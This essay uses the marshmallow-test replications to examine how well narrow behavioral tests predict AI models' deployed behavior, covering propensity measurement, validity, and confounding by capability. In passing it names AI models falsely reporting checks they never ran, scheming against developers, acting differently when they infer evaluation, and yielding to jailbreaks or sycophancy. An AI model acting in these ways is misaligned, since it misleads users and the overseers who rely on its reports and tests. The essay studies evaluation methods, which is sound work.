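# What the marshmallow test replications teach about predicting AI behavior from narrow tests

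## What a behavioral test of an AI model is meant to predict

In a behavioral test of an AI model, researchers give the model a set of scenarios, record what it does or answers, and turn the record into a score. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn to write text from enormous amounts of existing text and that increasingly run code, search the web or send messages for users. Companies test a model this way before they release it, and governments and customers read the results. These readers care about how the model will behave in deployment, when real users and organizations use it in many situations that no tester thought of. A test is narrow when its scenarios are all of one kind. The narrower the test, the more its readers have to assume about how the model will behave in other kinds of situations.

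Psychology has a famous precedent in the marshmallow test, which Walter Mischel and colleagues developed at Stanford University around 1970. An experimenter offered a preschool child one treat now or two if the child waited, and timed how long the child waited. Early follow-ups linked longer waits to better results at school and in adult life, but larger studies later found much weaker links.

The marshmallow test and behavioral tests of AI models both use a short artificial task to support a claim about behavior far outside it. Each part of this analogy has to be checked separately, because some parts may hold where others fail. Published work touches on the analogy without checking its parts. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents tests for 28 tendencies of AI models and mentions the marshmallow test in a single sentence, which calls it contested.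 *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) comes closer to the analogy. It takes up psychologists' long debate about whether character or circumstance explains what people do, and points out that many moral tests of language models assume the models have stable values or traits.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a model can do. Other tests measure what a model tends to do when it has several options. Researchers call a tendency to behave a certain way across a range of situations a propensity or disposition. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, describes capabilities as what a model can do when testers push it to its limit, and propensities as what it does by default.

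In July 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in *When can we trust model evaluations?* that good governance would need tests of both what a model can do and what it would do. If capability tests show that the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, its developers can go ahead and train it. Once a model might be able to cause one, someone has to find out whether it would try.

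Arithmetic makes a simple capability test. Testers give the model multiplication problems, starting with two-digit numbers and then using longer ones, and count the right answers. The limit of the model's skill is the length at which that count drops sharply.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how to measure a tendency with an example in which a model has to choose the pot that holds more money. The red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. Any current model can tell which number is larger, so a model that keeps choosing red has a preference for red. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a much stronger preference would make the model choose red, so a tester can measure the preference's strength by varying the gap. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues kept their test questions easy because nobody could tell a bias from a lack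 of skill on a hard question.

They also point to a mathematical difference. More capability never hurts, so the chance of success on a task rises steadily with it. A tendency can be too weak or too strong. Take their question about risk, which offers $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, or a 1 percent chance of $500. On average these bring $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious model takes the sure $10, a reckless one takes the long shot, and the best choice lies between them. Their formula for the chance of success is, up to a scaling factor,

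σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the model's position on the scale from reckless to timid, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off at those limits, and σ is a curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Well inside the range both factors are close to 1. Outside it one of them drops toward 0, so the whole curve has the shape of a hill. Without the upper limit only the first factor remains, and that is the standard curve for a capability.

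*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities differently, by what changes the behavior. Behavior that reflects a capability changes with the difficulty of the task, while behavior that reflects a propensity changes with the incentives, such as whether the user seems malicious or whether anyone seems to be watching. (The paper counts both as dispositions, a wider use of the word than usual.) The two accounts are compatible, and the second is more useful for prediction because it identifies what a tester has to vary.

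### From a score to deployment

Five steps lead from a test to a forecast. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a study that gave the marshmallow test to eight language models from 2024 and 2025, illustrates them well.

1. **Scenario.** The model plays a game of 20 steps in text. At each step it can take one point, which ends the game, or wait. Waiting to the end brings two points.
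2. **Recorded behavior.** The model writes either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow," and software logs the reply.
3. **Score.** Over 84,540 runs of the game, the models took the early reward in roughly one run in six.
4. **Claimed disposition.** Bogdanov and colleagues call the quality under study temporal consistency, which roughly means sticking to a course over time.
5. **Expected behavior in deployment.** A reader might now expect that a model with a good score will see a long piece of office work through to the end.

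Bogdanov and colleagues write that their controlled setting is not a proxy for full deployment, but readers of test results often treat them as if they showed how a model will behave in deployment.

Inferring a model's disposition from its score is already unreliable. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), a companion study, reports 19,200 runs of a similar game with one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ate early in 24 percent of them. But the researchers had told the model to play various characters. When it played a child, the odds of its eating in any given minute were 66 times as high as when it played an adult. When they removed both the ages and the instructions about craving sweets, nearly every run lasted to the end. So the 24 percent holds only for this model and this mixture of instructions.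 Romero-Alvarado and colleagues make the same criticism of tests of tendencies in general, that a single summary figure depends on which situations the testers happened to include.

Voudouris and colleagues would therefore replace the single figure with a curve showing how the probability of a behavior changes with the situation. They compare this to measuring the fragility of a wine glass. A fragile glass would break if something struck it hard enough, and an engineer measures its fragility by increasing the force until it breaks. For an AI model, they write the probability as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behavior, π the features of the situation and θ the properties of the model. A tester holds the model fixed and varies the situation. It is hard to know which features to vary, and they admit that no mature theory identifies them for most behaviors of AI models.

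Predicting a model's behavior in deployment from its dispositions also requires knowing how common each situation is in use. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 40 percent of conversations with a skilled manipulator and never otherwise, and that one in a thousand conversations is of this kind. Its overall rate in deployment is then 0.4 per thousand conversations. A headline could correctly report either figure.

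### Ranking models and forecasting rates

A test can predict behavior in two senses. It can rank models correctly, so that the model with the worst score also behaves worst in use, or it can forecast how often a particular model will do something. The marshmallow studies made the first kind of prediction by comparing children who waited longer with children who waited less. A company about to release a model to millions of people usually needs a forecast for that model.

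The invented figures in the table show how far apart the results of a stress test and an everyday test can be. Each figure is the number of times, per 1,000 conversations, that a model reports having run a check it never ran. The stress test uses prompts that testers wrote to provoke this behavior, and the everyday test uses 1,000 ordinary requests.

| Model | Deployment | Stress test | Everyday test |
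|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 12 |
| B | 11 | 200 | 13 |
| C | 12 | 300 | 10 |
| D | 13 | 400 | 11 |

The stress test puts the four models in the right order, but its rates are ten to thirty times too high. It also makes D look four times as bad as A, when D's real rate is 13 to A's 10. The everyday test's rates are all within 2 per 1,000 of the real ones, but it gets the order badly wrong.

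Researchers usually report the success of a ranking as a correlation. They first calculate each column's standard deviation, which is a typical distance from the average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). The deployment column has an average of 11.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1; the stress-test column has an average of 250 and a standard deviation of 112. They then convert each figure to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below its column's average. Model A is 1.34 below in both columns. To get the correlation, they multiply each model's two numbers and average the products. The correlation runs from 1, when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, through 0, when there is no straight-line relation, to −1, when they lie exactly on a falling one. The correlation with deployment is 1 for the stress test and −0.6 for the everyday test.

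That calculation removes each column's average and spread, which a rate forecast depends on. A high correlation is therefore no evidence that the forecast rates are right, though it can help in forecasting them. In the table, dividing the stress score by 100 and adding 9 always gives the deployment figure. Someone who knew the deployment figures of older models could work out this rule and apply it to a new model. The forecast would then depend on the new model following the same rule.

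The everyday test fails at ranking for a simpler reason. When a behavior occurs 10 times per 1,000 conversations, chance alone will move the count by about 3 in either direction from one batch of 1,000 to the next, which is enough to hide a difference of a single case. The wrong order does little harm here because the four models behave almost alike.

Real tests often resemble the stress test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes the usual tests before release as a mix of prompts that testers choose for being difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI considers such tests better for rare and severe risks, which might never turn up among ordinary requests. For problems that users are likely to meet, it prefers to take past conversations, have the new model write the replies and count what goes wrong. Benchmarks, the standardized tests of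 capability, have a related limit. Voudouris and colleagues note that benchmark averages came into use for ranking systems, and that people later read them as measurements of something inside each system.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are. To check a ranking of models, a tester can split the scenarios into two halves, score every model on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. For a single model, the simplest check is to run the same scenario again, which matters because many models pick their words partly at random. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a joint agenda by researchers from more than a dozen universities and institutes, treats a single response as one draw from a distribution. It recommends that researchers report the number of draws, the whole spread of answers and how much a result changes when the wording does. *On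 Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* finds that nearly all studies of benchmark performance report accuracy but not whether the system would give the same answer twice.

A behavioral test must be reliable, but reliability is easy to overrate. Scoring models by the number of letters in their names would be perfectly reliable but would not help predict their behavior.

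Predictive validity is how closely test scores track a criterion, the later or wider behavior that the test is supposed to predict. It is usually reported as a correlation, which doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. In AI research the criterion is often another test. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* compares the company's earlier tests of skills needed for scheming (roughly, covertly pursuing a goal against the developers' wishes) with tests from December 2024 that aimed at scheming more directly. The earlier tests had limited power to predict results on the later ones, though Apollo warns against drawing broad conclusions from this. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had more success: tendencies that they estimated on one set of questions predicted behavior on tasks they had held back. But they had used instructions to push the models toward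 one extreme or the other, and subjects that differ a lot are easier to tell apart. Neither study used behavior in deployment as its criterion.

Construct validity is whether a test measures the quality it is named after. According to *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, an essay from early 2024, tests named for honesty were in fact measuring truthfulness. A model is honest if it says what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true. A model that learns more facts will therefore score higher on these tests even if it is no more honest. The score could still have good predictive validity for the number of false statements users receive, but it could be worthless for predicting whether a model would hide something it knows, even though the test is named for honesty.

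Ranking models by a single score also hides how they differ. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) want testers to publish a profile instead, which could show that one model is more accurate than another but also easier to talk out of a correct answer. A profile takes more work to validate, because each measure in it needs its own evidence of reliability and validity.

### Which parts of the analogy need checking

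In some respects, a model is easier to test than a child. Testers can run a model through thousands of versions of a scenario, while a psychologist could hardly give the same four-year-old the marshmallow test a thousand times. A model's developer can also often check a test's predictions soon after release by looking for the same behavior in records of the model's use. Mischel's team had to wait for the children to grow up and then look at school results, which are very different from waiting for a treat.

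*AI Behavioral Science* lists several other differences that make the inference harder: a company can alter a model between two tests without telling anyone, one model can take on many characters with different habits, and a model may behave differently when it infers that someone is evaluating it. A model's training data may also include accounts of the classic experiments, which few preschoolers would have read. In the two game studies, one of the two answers a model could give was "I eat the marshmallow," which could have pointed it to Mischel's test.

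## The marshmallow test, its forecasts and its replications

The marshmallow test began as a way to study how young children manage to wait, and researchers only later asked whether it predicted anything. Between 1968 and 1974, Mischel and his students ran experiments with 653 children at the Bing School, a preschool at Stanford that mostly took the children of faculty and students. *Predicting Adolescent Cognitive and Self-Regulatory Competencies From Preschool Delay of Gratification* (Shoda, Mischel and Peake, 1990) describes the procedure and reports the follow-up that produced the best-known numbers.

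The experimenter took one child at a time into a bare room, played with some toys, promised more play later, and seated the child at a table with a bell. The child then chose between one marshmallow and two, one pretzel stick and two, or sometimes one plastic poker chip and two. The researchers had tested each pair beforehand so that the better reward would be attractive, but not so much better that waiting became easy. The experimenter then explained that the child would be left alone and would get the preferred reward by waiting for the experimenter to return. The child could ring the bell at any time to bring the experimenter back at once, but would then get only the other reward. After checking that the child had understood, the experimenter left.

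The score was the number of seconds until the child rang the bell. If the child never rang it, the experimenter came back after 15 minutes, or 20 in some of the experiments. Shoda and colleagues counted anything over 15 minutes as 15. The children they later followed up were about four years and four months old when they took the test.

### The diagnostic condition

The researchers kept changing the set-up to find out what makes waiting hard. In some experiments the rewards lay in plain view, and in others the experimenter covered them. In some experiments she also suggested something to think about, which could be helpful ("think fun") or unhelpful (thinking about the treats).

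When the treats were covered, most children could wait a fairly long time without help, and the advice to think about fun things made no significant difference. When the treats were in view and the experimenter gave no advice, children had to find their own way of coping, such as turning their attention to something else. Shoda and colleagues reasoned that only this version would show how good a child was at finding such strategies. If the treats were out of sight, the waiting time might mostly reflect how much the child wanted that particular treat. If the experimenter gave advice, it would partly reflect how the child responded to it. They called the version with visible treats and no advice the diagnostic condition, and they expected it to be the one that predicted later life.

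### What the Stanford follow-ups found

The first follow-up pooled children from different experimental conditions. Mischel, Shoda and Peake (1988), in *The nature of adolescent competencies predicted by preschool delay of gratification*, compared the waiting times of 95 children with personality ratings their parents gave about ten years later. Parents rated children who had waited longer as more competent academically and socially, and better at handling stress.

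For the 1990 paper, the team wrote to many more families. Of the 653 children, 550 had done a standard version of the test. The letters probably reached the parents of 404, and the parents of 185 returned at least one usable questionnaire. Those 185 children had waited about a minute longer on average than the children of parents who did not reply, but the difference could be due to chance. Parents also reported scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, for 94 of the 185. These reports seem trustworthy, because the company that runs the SAT found records for 69 names, and its scores correlated with the parents' reports at .94.

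Splitting 94 children over four conditions left few in each.

| Treats | Advice | Average wait (minutes) | Correlation with SAT verbal | Correlation with SAT math | Children with SAT scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In view | None | 6.1 | .42 | .57 | 35 |
| Covered | None | 9.8 | −.12 | −.31 | 33 |
| In view | Given | 8.6 | −.40 | −.26 | 14 |
| Covered | Given | 9.8 | −.21 | −.23 | 12 |

(The average waits are for all 185 children.) Only the two correlations in the diagnostic condition were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce correlations that far from zero less than 5 percent of the time. In the diagnostic condition, waiting time also correlated significantly with parents' ratings on 12 of 14 questions about coping and competence. In the other three conditions combined, 3 of 42 such correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Among children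 with equal SAT scores, those who had waited longer still got better ratings for self-control in frustrating situations, so school ability did not fully account for the link between waiting and the ratings.

Shoda and colleagues warned that with so few children "the obtained coefficients could very well exaggerate the magnitude of the true association," and they asked for replications with other populations. They also named a likely confounder, a factor that affects both the test score and the later outcome. A stable home and steady parenting might help a child to wait at four and to do well at eighteen. The result became widely known without these warnings. A page for psychology teachers from the publisher Macmillan describes how the idea that one act by a preschooler could predict the course of a life reached Barack Obama's conversation and Sesame Street's Cookie Monster.

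### How much 35 children can show

Another 35 children from the same preschool would have given a different correlation. To see how different, statisticians use a transformation that Ronald Fisher devised. Sample correlations spread out unevenly around the true value, because none can be higher than 1, and Fisher's transformation makes the spread roughly even:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = .57 this gives z = 0.6475. On this scale the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, depends only on the number of children n. It is 1/√(n − 3), which for 35 children is 1/√32, or 0.1768. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

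0.6475 ± 0.3465, or 0.3010 to 0.9940

Converting both ends back into correlations, with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1), gives an interval from .29 to .76. The same steps give .10 to .66 for the verbal score. Shoda and colleagues reported both intervals. With only 35 children, the study can't distinguish a true correlation of .3, which would make the test a weak predictor, from one of .75, which would make it among the strongest in psychology.

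Results that become famous tend to overstate the true effect. With 35 children, a correlation has to reach about .33 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is .25, only about three in ten studies of this size would get a significant result, and the correlations in those studies would average about .43. Anyone who heard only of the significant results would think the link was nearly twice as strong as it is. Statisticians call this a Type M (magnitude) error. Collins (2018), in *The marshmallow test held up OK*, an essay on the later replication, points out that a large project to repeat psychology experiments found effects about half the size of the originals. Given that record, a smaller correlation in the marshmallow replication was to be expected.

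The same thing happened on a small scale in the Stanford data. In the first follow-up, waiting time in the diagnostic condition correlated at .73 with ratings of academic competence, but only 13 children had ratings. In the larger follow-up, the correlation for the most similar question was .37, among 43 children. Most of the correlations that the first follow-up found in the other conditions disappeared in the larger sample.

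In the Stanford result, the contrast between conditions is better supported than the headline figures. When children were given no advice, waiting time correlated with the math score at .57 if the treats were in view and at −.31 if they were covered. These correlations differ by 0.97 on Fisher's scale, nearly four standard errors, and Shoda and colleagues had predicted that the visible-treat condition would be the informative one. Hiding the marshmallow seems to have changed what the waiting time measured, whatever the true size of the link.

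### A larger and more varied sample

Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, used data from a study that had recruited families at ten sites across the United States when their children were born. The children took a version of the marshmallow test at four and a half, with the treat in view and no advice on how to wait, so all were in the diagnostic condition. At 15 they took math and reading tests, whose scores Watts and colleagues averaged into one achievement score, and their mothers filled in a checklist of behavior problems. The study had complete results for 918 children.

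This was a fairly loose repetition, because the interviewer came back after 7 minutes instead of 15 or 20. At that point, 55 percent of the children were still waiting. A time limit hides differences, since a child who would have given up after eight minutes gets the same score as one who would have waited an hour. The problem was worst among children whose mothers had finished college, 68 percent of whom waited the full time. Watts and colleagues therefore concentrated on the 552 children whose mothers had no college degree, 45 percent of whom waited the full time. They also chose this group because programs that try to build self-control are mostly meant for less privileged children, and the Stanford studies had hardly included any.

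Waiting time correlated with achievement at age 15 at .24 among those 552 children and at .30 across all 918. Both correlations are well below Stanford's, which were .57 for the math score and .42 for the verbal score. But both are inside the confidence interval for Stanford's verbal correlation, and .30 is just inside the interval for its math correlation.

We can turn these numbers into forecasts if we suppose that both waiting time and achievement follow bell curves. Of 100 children who wait longer than average, the number who will also do better than average at school is then 100 × (½ + arcsin(r)/π), where r is the correlation. This gives 69 children for a correlation of .57 and 60 for a correlation of .30, compared with 50 by guessing. We can learn something about a large group of children from such a forecast, but very little about any one child.

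On behavior, Shoda and colleagues had found correlations with parents' ratings that were about as strong as those with the SAT, but Watts and colleagues found almost none. Among the 552, waiting time correlated with mothers' reports of behavior problems at −.06, too weak to distinguish from zero. They also found virtually no link with other measures, including the teenagers' own reports of risky behavior.

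### What happened when controls came in

Waiting time was only one of many things that differed between these children. Those who waited the full 7 minutes came, on average, from richer homes with more books and toys, had mothers with larger vocabularies, and already did better on tests. To control for such a factor is to estimate how achievement differs between children who waited for different lengths of time but are alike on that factor. With a single control the calculation is short:

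β = (r(w,a) − r(w,c) × r(c,a)) / (1 − r(w,c)²)

Here r(w,a) is the correlation between waiting and achievement, r(w,c) is the one between waiting and the control, and r(c,a) is the one between the control and achievement. The coefficient β is the number of standard deviations by which achievement rises when waiting time rises by one standard deviation and the control stays the same. Without a control, β equals r(w,a).

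Watts and colleagues published the correlations that the formula needs, for all 918 children. Family income correlates at .30 with waiting and at .40 with achievement at age 15. (They used the logarithm of income so that a few very rich families would not dominate.) Controlling for income lowers the coefficient for waiting from .30 to (.30 − .30 × .40) / (1 − .30²), or about .20. The children also took a short math test around the same time as the marshmallow test, and it correlates at .37 with waiting and at .56 with later achievement. Controlling for the math test alone lowers the coefficient to .11.

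Watts and colleagues controlled for dozens of such factors in two batches. The background batch covered the child and the home up to age three: income, the mother's education and vocabulary, ethnicity, birth weight, temperament at six months, early tests of mental development, and an observer's ratings of the home. A later batch added the children's abilities at the time of the marshmallow test, such as early math, naming letters and remembering sentences, along with any behavior problems.

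| Outcome | No controls | Background | Background and skills at 4½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mothers without a degree (552 children)* | | | |
| Achievement in first grade | .28 | .10 | .05 |
| Achievement at 15 | .24 | .08 | .05 |
| Behavior problems at 15 | −.06 | −.03 | .00 |
| *Mothers with a degree (366 children)* | | | |
| Achievement at 15 | .17 | .06 | .01 |

The standard errors for achievement at 15 are about .03 in the larger group, so a coefficient of .08 is still distinguishable from zero but one of .05 is not. The figures for the children of college graduates are less certain because there were fewer of these children and so many reached the time limit. Watts and colleagues could not tell whether the two groups really differed.

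They also looked for a point at which extra waiting stopped mattering. They compared children who gave up within 20 seconds, 23 percent of the group without college-educated mothers, with those who lasted longer. Before any controls, children who lasted between 20 seconds and 2 minutes scored .35 standard deviations higher at 15 than those who gave up within 20 seconds, those who lasted between 2 and 7 minutes scored .46 higher, and those who waited the full time scored .65 higher. With the background controls, the three advantages became .23, .30 and .23, and the differences among these three groups were no longer detectable.

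This doesn't fit the Stanford explanation well. Shoda and colleagues thought that waiting time predicted later success because it reflected a child's skill at finding strategies, but waiting 20 seconds doesn't take much of a strategy. Watts and colleagues suggest that the test may instead measure impulse control, but when they added a separate measure of attention and impulsiveness, it accounted for only about a quarter of the link with achievement. Waiting correlated more strongly with the math test than with any other measure taken at the same age. For a test of self-control, that is a problem of construct validity, however well the test predicts achievement.

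### The same children at 26

In 2017 and 2018, 702 people from this study answered a survey about their lives at age 26. The researchers had published their analysis plan in advance, which limits the freedom to search for favorable results. Waiting time at age four and a half correlated with two of nine outcomes. People who had waited longer tended to have more years of education (a correlation of .17) and a lower body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height (−.17). Waiting time had no detectable link with earnings, debt, depression, drug use, risk-taking, impulsive behavior or contact with the police.

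The link with education fell to .04 after controls for basic demographic facts, including family income and the mother's schooling. The coefficient for body mass index was −.11 with the demographic controls, and fell to −.07, no longer distinguishable from zero, after controls for the home and early development were added. When the researchers scored the test as pass or fail, those who had waited the full 7 minutes still had a lower index at 26 with every control in place, by .17 of a standard deviation. A test that uses food might well predict something about eating, but that way of scoring was not in the published plan, and this is one significant result among many comparisons. A mid-life follow-up of the original Stanford children found no detectable link between waiting at preschool and how well off they had become.

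### The replies

Newspapers treated the 2018 paper as a failed replication, and several psychologists and economists objected. Michaelson and Munakata (2020), in *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions*, independently analyzed the same children. They registered their plan in 2017 and finished the analysis before Watts and colleagues published theirs. They scored the marshmallow test as pass or fail, analyzed children of all backgrounds together, and looked at five outcomes at age 15. Children who had passed did better on three: academic achievement, social skills and problem behavior. Only the link with problem behavior remained after they controlled for the child's score on the same outcome at age four.

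So one team found a link with behavior and the other did not, in the same data, but their results are closer than that suggests. Michaelson and Munakata report a difference of .23 standard deviations between children who passed and children who did not, with F = 9.38 on 754 degrees of freedom. With only one predictor, r² = F / (F + 754), so the correlation is about −.11. In Watts and colleagues' figures for all 918 children, behavior problems correlated at −.04 with passing the test and −.06 with waiting time. Because those figures include all the children, the choice to focus on less privileged children can't be the main reason for the disagreement. The measure of behavior probably matters more. Watts and colleagues averaged two scales from the mothers' checklist, which left out some kinds of problem, while Michaelson and Munakata built a broader measure. Michaelson and Munakata's broader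 choices did not always produce stronger correlations. By the same arithmetic, passing correlated with their measure of achievement at .14, about half of the .27 that Watts and colleagues found with theirs.

Michaelson and Munakata then asked why the test predicted problem behavior. Using repeated reports from age 4 to 15, they estimated each child's level of problem behavior at 15 and calculated how much of the variance various factors could account for. Passing the marshmallow test accounted for 2.7 percent by itself, 17 percent together with a measure of self-control, and 30 percent together with a measure of social support. Once the model included either self-control or social support, they detected no additional contribution from the marshmallow test. They conclude that the test predicts problem behavior mainly because it reflects a supportive early environment, in which children learn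 that a promised treat will come.

That reading is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The measures of self-control and social support average observations from age 4 to 15, so they overlap with the behavior they are supposed to explain. A boy who gets into fights at 12 may receive less support that year as a result. The comparison also depends on how well each factor was measured, because the better-measured of two equally important factors will look more important.

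In *Re-Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Falk, Kosse and Pinger (2020) directly compared the Stanford study with the 2018 study by Watts and colleagues. LMU's *Is the marshmallow test still valid?* (2019), an account from Kosse's university in Munich, describes their two main objections to the 2018 study. They estimate that its shorter time limit alone explains a third of the difference between the old and new results. They also think Watts and colleagues controlled for too much. When they controlled only for clear confounders, they still found a fairly strong link between waiting and school achievement. Kosse says the new data essentially confirm Mischel's finding, with a somewhat smaller effect.

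Doebel, Michaelson and Munakata (2020), in *Good Things Come to Those Who Wait*, also objected to the controls. As Michaelson and Munakata put it, waiting grows out of a child's abilities and surroundings, and if an analysis controls for all of those, it is hard to say what the remaining coefficient measures. Watts and Duncan replied in *Controlling, Confounding, and Construct Clarity* that the controls are meant to estimate the effect of a hypothetical program that makes children better at waiting and changes nothing else about them or their homes.

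### Forecast and cause

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A forecaster wants to predict how a child will do at school from how long the child waited. If children from richer homes both wait longer and learn more, waiting time is still useful for that prediction, whatever the reason for the link, so controls don't refute the forecast. Collins makes this point about the 2018 result, noting that the controls predicted achievement better than the marshmallow test did, but that nobody had claimed the test was the best or only predictor.

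If family income explains the link between waiting and grades, teaching a child to wait will not improve the child's grades, however well waiting used to predict them, because the lessons don't make the family richer. This is why Watts and colleagues used two sets of controls. The background controls remove the influence of things that even an ambitious preschool program could hardly change. Adding controls for the child's skills at age four and a half gives an estimate for a narrow program, which would teach tricks for waiting without changing the child's general abilities. Watts told the Association for Psychological Science that such a program "will probably have very small effects on later outcomes."

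Controls can also remove too much of an effect. Methodologists call this over-control, and it can happen even when every control looks like an ordinary confounder. The Institute for Family Studies raised one version, in which a poor home might weaken a child's self-control, and weak self-control might then harm the child's schooling. Controlling for the home would shrink the marshmallow coefficient, even though weak self-control did harm schooling.

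This only works because the marshmallow test is an imperfect measure of self-control, which invented numbers make easier to see. Suppose that self-control is the only thing that affects achievement, and that the two correlate at .6. The marshmallow test is a rough measure of self-control and correlates with it at .5. A large batch of background measures, taken together, correlates with it at .8, because homes shape self-control so strongly. If nothing else connects these things, the test will correlate with achievement at .5 × .6 = .30, the background measures will correlate with achievement at .8 × .6 = .48, and the test will correlate with the background measures at .5 × .8 = .40. Now control for background:

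(.30 − .40 × .48) / (1 − .40²) = .13

The link has shrunk by more than half, even though background affects achievement here only through self-control. This happened because the background measures tracked self-control better than the brief marshmallow test did.

The same correlations of .30, .48 and .40 would also arise if a good background directly raised both waiting time (by .40) and achievement (by .43), and waiting itself raised achievement by .13. We can't tell from these correlations alone which explanation is right. That would take other evidence, such as an experiment that improves children's self-control and follows them for years.

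In the first of these worlds, the critics would be right that self-control matters a great deal and that the small adjusted coefficient hides it. Watts and colleagues would also be right that coaching children to wait for marshmallows does nothing for their grades, because the coaching changes the test result without changing self-control. The adjusted coefficient could not support the conclusion that self-control is unimportant, or that money is what counts. Collins complains in *Is the marshmallow test just a measure of affluence?* that some commentators concluded that money is what counts anyway, from a study that was never designed to test it.

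Controlling for skills at four and a half may also remove some of the quality under study. A preschooler who does well on a math test has understood the questions, but has also paid attention to an adult and kept going when the problems got harder. These habits may be a large part of what the marshmallow test measures, and comparing only children with equal math scores would then remove some of the differences in them. The controls are reasonable if the ability to delay gratification means a narrow skill at leaving a treat alone, but not if it means a broad trait that also helps with arithmetic.

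Forecasters can't ignore controls altogether. A coefficient of .05 means that a school that already knows a child's test scores and family background would learn almost nothing more from a marshmallow test. Forecasts also become less accurate when applied to a new group. If waiting predicts grades mainly because both go with income, it will predict them poorly among children whose families all earn about the same. The raw correlation is a safe guide only for children much like those it was measured in, and only when the test is given in the same way.

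The same distinction applies to tests of AI models. A customer choosing between two finished models needs a forecast, and a score can help even if nobody knows why it predicts. A developer who trains a model until it passes the test is doing something more like coaching the child. The training raises the score but may make it less predictive. In the Stanford experiments, children who had the treats in view and had been told what to think about waited 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.1 for those who got no advice, and their longer waits no longer went with higher SAT scores. This is only a hint that coaching can weaken a test's predictions, because SAT scores were available for just 14 of the coached children.

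## Confounding and small samples when AI models are compared

If AI models that score better on a safety test also behave better in another situation, other factors could be affecting both results. In the marshmallow data, most of a similar correlation disappeared after researchers controlled for family background and early ability. Among AI models, a more capable model may do better on both tests, or one company may have trained its models well for both. A model may also refuse nearly everything, or fail to understand either scenario. If another AI model grades the answers, it may give higher grades to the same writing style on both tests.

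### General capability

Language models that do well on one capability benchmark usually do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models' results on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Safety tests also require reading, knowledge and reasoning, so greater capability could easily raise scores on them too.

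Researchers can check for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores go together among models of equal capability. With t for the test, b for the behavior it should predict and g for general capability, the formula is

(r(t,b) − r(t,g) × r(b,g)) / √((1 − r(t,g)²) × (1 − r(b,g)²))

Suppose the test correlates at .50 with the behavior and at .70 with capability, and capability correlates at .60 with the behavior. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of .70 × .60 = .42 between the test and the behavior. Subtracting this from .50 leaves .08, and dividing by √(.51 × .64), or .571, gives a partial correlation of about .14 after controlling for capability.

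A customer could still use the test to compare strong models with weak ones, but an ordinary capability benchmark would predict the behavior better, at .60. The customer would learn very little from using the test to compare equally capable models.

Even the partial correlation of .14 may be too high, because capability benchmarks are imperfect measures of capability. If the benchmark in this example has a reliability of .8, a fifth of the variance in its scores is noise. Correcting for that noise raises the two correlations with capability to .78 and .67 and lowers the partial correlation to −.05. Controlling for a noisy benchmark removes too little of the influence of capability, whereas critics in the marshmallow debate worried that the controls removed too much.

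### Safetywashing and later evidence

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmark scores track capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated that score with the models' results on many safety benchmarks. They used Spearman correlations, which compare the models' rankings rather than the sizes of their scores.

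| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | .79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | .33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around a model's rules | −.31 |
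| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at .68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with general capability about as strongly as another capability benchmark would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. As capability increased, scores rose on the ethics benchmark that tested knowledge and fell on the two that tested tendencies. But Ren and colleagues advised researchers to measure the correlation each time rather than guess it from a benchmark's subject.

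Some researchers read a high correlation between models' capability and their scores on a benchmark as a sign that the benchmark is probably measuring capability. The correlation could also arise if companies gave their most capable models the most safety training. Controlling for capability would then remove some of the effect of that training, much as controlling for a child's home environment can remove some of the effect of self-control.

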